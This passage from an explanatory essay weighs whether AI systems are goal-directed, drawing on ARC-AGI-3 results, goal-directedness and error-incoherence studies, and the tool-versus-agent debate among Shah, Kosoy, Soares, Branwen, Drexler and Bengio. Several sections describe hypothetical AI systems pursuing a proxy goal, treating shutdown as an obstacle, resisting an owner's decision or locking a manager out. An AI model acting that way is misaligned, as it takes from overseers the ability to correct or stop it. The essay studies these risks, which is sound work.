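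The best AI score was 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a like-for-like test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With this harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With this harness, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. OpenAI reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).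 A low score on the standard test can therefore be partly due to information the model no longer has, which makes it weaker evidence of poor generalisation than it seems.

How Astra played matters more for this dispute than its score. It kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize also tested it in a setup where it could write and run code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra began with a program for solving mazes, added the rules of combat, and then modelled the moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what it observed.

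This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that models just try one stock strategy after another. It is also an unusually clear example of the structure that Wentworth wanted a theorem to find, in which the world model and the search process are separate parts. Here both parts are in files that anyone can read, so there is no need to look for them in the network's activity. The network wrote the planner and plays the game together with it.

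A defender of Cunningham's theory could reply that Astra only had to combine common parts, because mazes, guards and patrols are familiar from other games. That may be true, but Astra had to find out by experiment which parts it needed, in a game nobody had explained to it. People also solve new problems by combining familiar parts, so if the theory allows that models can do this, its claim that they generalise worse than people is much weaker. ARC Prize is cautious for a different reason. The games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

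A high score does show something about goals, because ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the four abilities the benchmark tests. The player has to identify a state worth reaching when rewards are sparse. A system that does this, and corrects its course when it learns something new, chooses actions because of where they lead. Astra with its harness is therefore goal-directed within a game, in the ordinary sense of the term.

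Astra's pursuit of a win doesn't show that it has any goal once the game is over. Someone had set it the task of winning, even if it had to work out what winning meant. A system that adopts the goal of each task it is given might carry no goal from one task to the next.

### Whether models use the ability they have

To separate effort from ability, Tom Everitt and colleagues, who include Rohin Shah of the twitching robot, gave language models a set of building tasks. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores each model as follows:

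score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but only averages 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2 = 0.75, because it beat random choice by 1.5 cm when it could have beaten it by 2 cm.

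It is hard to find out what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues tested the skills separately, for example by asking a model only for the height of a single block. Each measurement was off by about 10%, so a careful model would average several measurements. They then simulated how well a model would build towers with the accuracy it showed on these tests. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

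Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

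One explanation is that the models had other goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to keep answers short or finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. The lookup-table accounts suggest another explanation, that a model has one habit for requests to measure and another for requests to build, and doesn't carry the first over into the second. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four main tasks, which seems to fit a general tendency better than a set of separate habits. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers would like to see the measure tried on hundreds of tasks.

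### The pull of a useless key

Raghu Arghal and colleagues later studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had it move towards a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid shown to it as text. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to how well it did. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

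The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a habit from training was interfering with its pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and neither "table" nor "agent" describes the model well on its own.

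They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but they were much worse at finding walls. An average of 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves, but others may well be sensible moves based on a faulty map.

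Another set of probes predicted the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, the best probe got the first move right 66% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Predictions of the first five moves were more accurate before the model had reasoned than afterwards, but the probe still got all five right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but informed guessing would do better because routes through a grid are repetitive.

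These results don't show that the model uses the map to choose its moves. When the researchers directly altered the model's activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had detected the map had no effect. A lookup table can contain the odds of a door without using them to plan, and a network might also contain a map that has little effect on its choice of moves.

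### Steady errors and scattered ones

Mistakes can also be evidence about goals. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time, while a system without a stable goal should go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models repeatedly on the same task and splitting their error into two parts:

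error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Suppose a coding task has four automatic tests, and a perfect program scores 1 on each. One model always passes the first two tests and fails the other two. Its average squared error is 0.5, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another model passes each test half the time, at random. Its average squared error is also 0.5, but half of that comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

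Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. The difficulty of long tasks doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers divided the attempts at each science question and programming task into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were more incoherent, although they were about as successful.

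Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

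Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because a system can fail consistently without having a goal. The twitching robot fails to reach the charger in the same way every time, so its error-incoherence is 0, as we would expect for a system that always pursued the same wrong outcome. A model that always fails a test because it lacks the skill also scores 0.

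The measure also depends on how we record the outcome. If we record only success or failure, the formula makes error-incoherence equal to the success rate. The random robot in the house, which reaches the charger in two moves one time in 18, would therefore score about 0.06 and look almost perfectly consistent, because it nearly always fails. Recording which room it ends up in would reveal the randomness.

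Scattered errors don't show that a system has no goal. An archer whose arrows land all around the bullseye is still aiming at it. The results count against these models having consistently pursued some other outcome on these tasks, but the models might have been pursuing the right one unreliably.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced this kind of unreliability. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, and the bias didn't change. An agent in the real world often can't undo its actions and start again, but it can correct itself in other ways, as Astra did by checking its predictions against the game. A system has to correct most of its errors to finish a task that takes weeks, so developers who want systems that can do this have a strong reason to train for coherence.

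Hägele and colleagues add a qualification. They believe the training objectives for the tasks they studied matched what people wanted fairly well. But they worry that if an objective is badly specified, a more capable model will learn it more accurately and pursue it more reliably, so most of the remaining error will come from the objective itself.

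## Can a system without goals be as useful as one with them?

Developers who want an AI system to finish a task that takes weeks will probably train it to keep aiming at the result. Shah considered such pressures in the post after the one about the twitching robot. He thought people would build goal-directed systems by default, because it is easy to phrase what we want from AI as goals. He also thought it was worth looking for other ways to get the same benefits.

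A system without goals can be just as useful for some tasks. A calculator, for example, has no goals and doesn't need any to add up a bill. The question is harder for long tasks in which something goes wrong along the way.

### A warehouse during a strike

Suppose a warehouse sells 100 crates a day and has room for 600. A simple ordering program follows one rule: if there are 300 crates or fewer and no delivery is due, order 300 more. Lorries bring each order from the port two days later, when 100 crates are left, so the stock goes back up to 400 and never runs out.

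Suppose the lorry drivers begin a ten-day strike just after the program has placed an order. The warehouse is empty by day 3. Once an order's delivery date has passed, the program no longer counts it as due and places another, so it orders on days 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the strike ends, 1,500 crates arrive at a warehouse with room for 600. The robot that kept pushing against the closed door failed in much the same way.

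The owner could add a rule for lorry strikes, such as booking a goods train, but that rule fails if a landslide closes the railway. A list of rules can only cover problems that somebody has foreseen, and the possible combinations of problems soon become too many to list.

Suppose the warehouse has 300 crates, and a train takes five days to arrange and then brings 80 crates a day. If the warehouse books the train but keeps selling 100 crates a day, it will be empty for two days before the first train arrives. If it limits sales to 60 a day but doesn't book a train, it will run out on day 5. If it does both, its stock will last exactly until the first train arrives.

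To find this plan, a program needs the three parts on Garrabrant's list: a target (such as never running out of crates), a model that predicts how each measure would affect the stock, and a search through combinations of measures. The ordering rule has none of these. The program also needs a loop that repeats the search whenever the situation changes, so that it can replace the plan if the railway cancels the train.

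A system with all of these is goal-directed, but the parts don't have to be in the same machine. If a manager keeps the target in mind and asks a program only for predictions, the program is part of a goal-directed system without being goal-directed itself. Much of the dispute about usefulness is over how long people would keep this arrangement.

### Reasons for handing over the goal

Shah's first argument for expecting goal-directed AI is about economic efficiency. People have goals, and they build AI systems to help achieve them. This only requires the person and the system to be goal-directed together. But if the system is much more intelligent than the person, it is probably best to leave most decisions to the system, which could then look mostly goal-directed on its own.

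Another reason is that people want results beyond human skill. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a famous 37th move that astonished expert players. Shah says that goal-directed behaviour is one of the few methods we know for exceeding human performance, and he calls this a good argument. He still suggests looking for alternatives:

- a person could decide each day what the system should do, and the system would plan only for that day;
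- the system could be corrigible, which roughly means that it helps people to correct it or switch it off;
- it could learn how people reason and then continue that reasoning for longer than a person could;
- it could remain uncertain about what people want, and ask when the options are very different.

In the warehouse, a system that plans only one day at a time has no reason to book the train, because booking it costs money today and brings no crates for five days. The manager has to think of the train and tell the system to book it. Shah doesn't claim that this arrangement is safe either, since very powerful planning over a single day could do a lot of damage.

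Shah also gave imitation as one way to build an agent that isn't goal-directed. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted this because if the person being imitated has a goal, the imitator can predict that person's actions in a new situation only by reasoning in much the same way. For example, a system that imitates an experienced manager during an unfamiliar strike has to work out how to keep the warehouse stocked.

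Shah replied that such a system would still differ from one with a goal of its own. If the owner decided to close the warehouse, an assistant that followed the owner's wishes would help close it, while a system whose own goal was to keep the warehouse full would have a reason to resist. He conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong name for this difference. The difference matters a great deal for safety, but the assistant isn't an example of usefulness without goals, because during the strike it still chooses its actions to keep the warehouse stocked, a goal it takes from the owner.

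A system that takes its goals from its user has disadvantages for some people. Wei Dai pointed out that a group might want to cooperate by building one agent that combines their goals in a form everyone can check. People might also trust a system with explicit goals more than one that obeys a stranger.

### Google Maps

The standard example of a planner without a goal is Google Maps. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a description of it by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The software considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. According to Karnofsky, agents and tools both calculate the best action, but an agent carries it out while a tool explains it to the user. Programmers can build the tool whenever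 they can separate calculating the action from carrying it out.

Shah also used Google Maps as an example when arguing against Kosoy. She replied that Google Maps plans only within a model people have given it, while she was concerned with systems that must build their own.

Kosoy also thought it made little difference whether a person or the AI carries out the plan. If the warehouse manager follows the plan blindly because they can't understand it, the manager is an extension of the system. If the manager does understand it, the system might as well carry it out once the manager has checked it. But the second case still relies on the manager's check, which gives them the chance to refuse a plan that includes bribing the strike's organisers. That chance to refuse is a large part of what makes a tool safer than an agent.

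Kosoy then distinguished two ways a system can come to make good plans. An intrinsically goal-directed system has an algorithm that contains all the necessary components from the start. An extrinsically goal-directed system tries to learn those components by emulating people. The terms describe where the ability to plan comes from, not who chooses the goal. For the warehouse, an intrinsically goal-directed system might combine a program that learns how deliveries work with another that searches for ways to keep the stock up. An extrinsically goal-directed one might learn to predict what an experienced manager would write when asked for a plan.

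She expects systems that learn to plan from people to be uncompetitive. Forecasting is hard when a system has no way to identify which features are important to forecast, and harder still if it must be very confident before it answers, to avoid catastrophic mistakes. Even a faster version of human thinking might need more data and computing power than an algorithm designed for planning. She accepts that such systems might be good enough if no AI could gain a decisive advantage until it was powerful enough to emulate people for long periods at high speed. Even then, somebody else's intrinsically goal-directed system might win by using computing power more efficiently.

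Shah answered that his view didn't depend on emulating people, because Google Maps doesn't emulate anyone. This is true, but Kosoy's original objection applies to Google Maps, since its makers supplied its model of the roads. Language models are harder to classify, because they learn about planning from people's writing but developers then often reward them for results.

### Does success on long tasks require wanting something?

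In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Nate Soares makes the stronger claim that an AI system's success at long tasks and its tendency to want things are more or less the same fact. He uses "wanting" to mean only that the system keeps returning to some target despite a wide variety of obstacles, and he makes no claim about feelings. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

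Soares acknowledges that this definition makes the claim close to a tautology. A system that keeps the warehouse stocked through a strike, a landslide and a cancelled train is returning to the same target each time. If it adopted a new target whenever a delivery failed, the warehouse would not stay stocked.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the system's target need not be the one its trainers intended. Humans evolved desires that led them to have many descendants in their ancestral environment, and then invented birth control. Similarly, a system trained to keep a warehouse full might come to pursue something that accompanied full shelves during training, such as a high number in the stock database. It would then treat any attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to keeping that number high.

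Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that this definition of wanting is too weak to support conclusions about danger. If you ask a language model how to keep a warehouse stocked, it can suggest ways round each obstacle. It can do the same if you ask how to empty the warehouse. The user controls what the model "wants" by changing the question, whereas arguments about AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what a system wants.

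One reader defended Soares by quoting his earlier argument that nobody can write a full plan for an unpredictable world in advance, because the plan would grow as fast as a lookup table. So a useful answer to "how do I keep the warehouse stocked?" might be to put a reasoning system in charge and let it respond to events.

The reply was that the manager can ask a new question whenever something happens. Another commenter described a system that works towards an objective for six months while a person rates each hour's actions by how much they seem to help. Such a system might aim only at a good rating for the current hour, even though its actions add up to a six-month project. In the warehouse, it would book the train as long as the manager could see why. Nobody in the discussion knew how much this kind of training would reduce performance. The system would probably do worst at plans whose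 merits the rater can't see, such as the kind that made AlphaGo famous.

Chess programs raise a related problem for Soares, who cites their play as a limited kind of wanting. One commenter pointed out that a program that plans many moves ahead does nothing if its opponent knocks over the board. Either the program wants to win, and we can infer little from that about its behaviour outside the game, or it doesn't, and long-term planning is possible without wanting. Another reader accepted Soares's argument for tasks full of surprises but doubted that it covered design work, such as drawing up plans for a rocket.

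Another participant in the discussion compared language models to calculators. A calculator's output depends only on its input, and it has no preferences about the outside world. If you put it inside a larger system that does have such preferences, the calculator is still a tool, although the whole system isn't. Similarly, a predictor in the warehouse could be a tool even if the program that consults it every hour and places orders is goal-directed.

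This is a good answer to the claim that competence at long tasks puts a goal into every part of the system, but it does less to reassure the manager. If the whole system locks the manager out to protect the stock, it hardly matters that the part making predictions has no goal. The calculator's main advantage is that an engineer can remove it from the loop and use it for something else.

A reviewer of Soares's post, writing for a collection of the year's best posts, noted that investors who complain that AI can't yet run a company and people who are relieved that it doesn't pursue long-term goals are describing the same limitation. If companies overcome it, those people will no longer have that reason to be relieved. The reviewer didn't think this made disaster inevitable, because a system might also have the goal of acting with integrity, which could outweigh its other goals when they conflict.

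### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

Branwen gives an economic reason to expect that people will not settle for tools. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time for each decision, and an AI does the rest s times faster than before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a task takes, speeding up the AI can make the whole task at most 1/h times as fast. When h is one half, even an instantaneous AI can only double the speed. This is Amdahl's law, and it implies that the person accounts for a larger share of the time as the AI gets faster.

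People can also make the results worse. Branwen reports that in contests where human players used chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later chose among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing humans made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Human players now mostly prepare the openings.

Branwen adds that users generally want the outcome itself, such as reaching their destination without having to drive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the book site If Anyone Builds It, also says that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them.

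The argument about speed is stronger for some tasks than for others. If the manager spends ten minutes approving a train that takes five days to arrange, the approval adds less than 0.2% to the time. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, a ten-minute delay would make the system worthless. So we should expect people to give up control much sooner in some industries than in others, unless they find approving plans too expensive or tedious.

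Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo learned first by predicting the moves of human players, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Choosing what to learn from can also reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose you want to find the temperature above which some fruit spoils, to within a thousandth of the possible range. You would need roughly a thousand trials if you picked temperatures at random, but only ten if you always tested the middle of the remaining range.

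The essay counts many other things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of an input to process and a training program's choice of examples. But these choices don't give a system preferences about the outside world. The halving method is a fixed rule that would work just as well for someone who didn't care about fruit. The argument shows that tools benefit from choosing what to compute and observe, but not that they need a goal for the warehouse.

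Branwen offers a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate. This may be true of ideal systems that have learned when to hold back, but the proof doesn't show which is cheaper or safer to build. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepted that people will build agents and that they will be useful, but he expected large models trained to predict a fixed set of data to supply most of the intelligence, with specialised agents drawing on them.

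### Comprehensive AI services

*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) includes a design of this general kind among the alternatives to a single system that maximises something. The engineer Eric Drexler described it in detail the same year as "comprehensive AI services". In his design, superhuman ability comes from a large collection of services, each of which performs a limited task with limited time and resources and then stops. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can improve without any single system improving itself.

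For the warehouse, one service would forecast how long the strike will last, another would find suppliers and trains, and a third would calculate the best limit on sales. The manager would compare the results and place the orders. None of the services would need a goal about whether the warehouse was full a week later, because each would finish when it delivered its answer.

The main objection is that somebody or something has to notice when the railway cancels the train and call the services again. If the manager does this, Branwen's argument about delay applies. If a coordinating program does it, that program and its services together have the target, the model, the search and the loop, so the combined system is goal-directed. It may still be easier to inspect than a single large network, since people can read what the services send to each other.

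Drexler makes an economic prediction, which Branwen summarises as narrow tools winning out despite the benefits of agency. He does not deny that people could build agents out of services, and according to a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he assumes that concerns about agents are important. This prediction seems plausible for work that people can divide into stable pieces, such as forecasting demand, but less plausible when most of the job is deciding what the pieces are.

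### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed another design, called "Scientist AI", which is meant to understand the world without acting on it. One of its two main parts generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability, and the other uses these theories to answer questions.

Suppose the owner asks how likely it is that the strike will last longer than five days. One theory, with a probability of 0.7, is that the drivers want a small pay rise, in which case the chance is 20%. The other, with a probability of 0.3, is that they are fighting planned job losses, in which case the chance is 90%. The answer combines both:

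0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

A system that relied only on the likelier theory would answer 20%, and the owner might decide not to book the train. The design tracks its uncertainty partly to avoid such overconfident answers. It has no target for the stock, so it should give the same estimate whether or not the owner will like the consequences.

Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI systems that do act. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. The design would then depend less on tools beating agents in the market, although companies would have to accept the delays and blocked actions.

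Their proposal was a research plan rather than a working system. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. Branwen's argument about learning is a challenge for the plan, because a scientist who can't choose experiments learns more slowly. A Scientist AI could rank experiments by how much they would probably reveal, and people could carry them out, but someone who wanted faster results could connect the AI directly to the laboratory.

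The main objection to the design is that it is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query it every hour for the order most likely to keep the warehouse stocked, and then place that order. Its lack of goals also doesn't stop people from asking it for help with something terrible. *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism* says that the core capabilities of a sufficiently strong system without goals of its own should be treated as riskier than nuclear weapons.

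The system's own answers could even tempt its owner to make the change. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the tool is itself an available resource, and the best plan may be to put it in charge. A Scientist AI wouldn't recommend this unprompted, because it only estimates probabilities. But if the owner asked whether the warehouse would run out less often with the AI placing the orders, the accurate answer might be yes.
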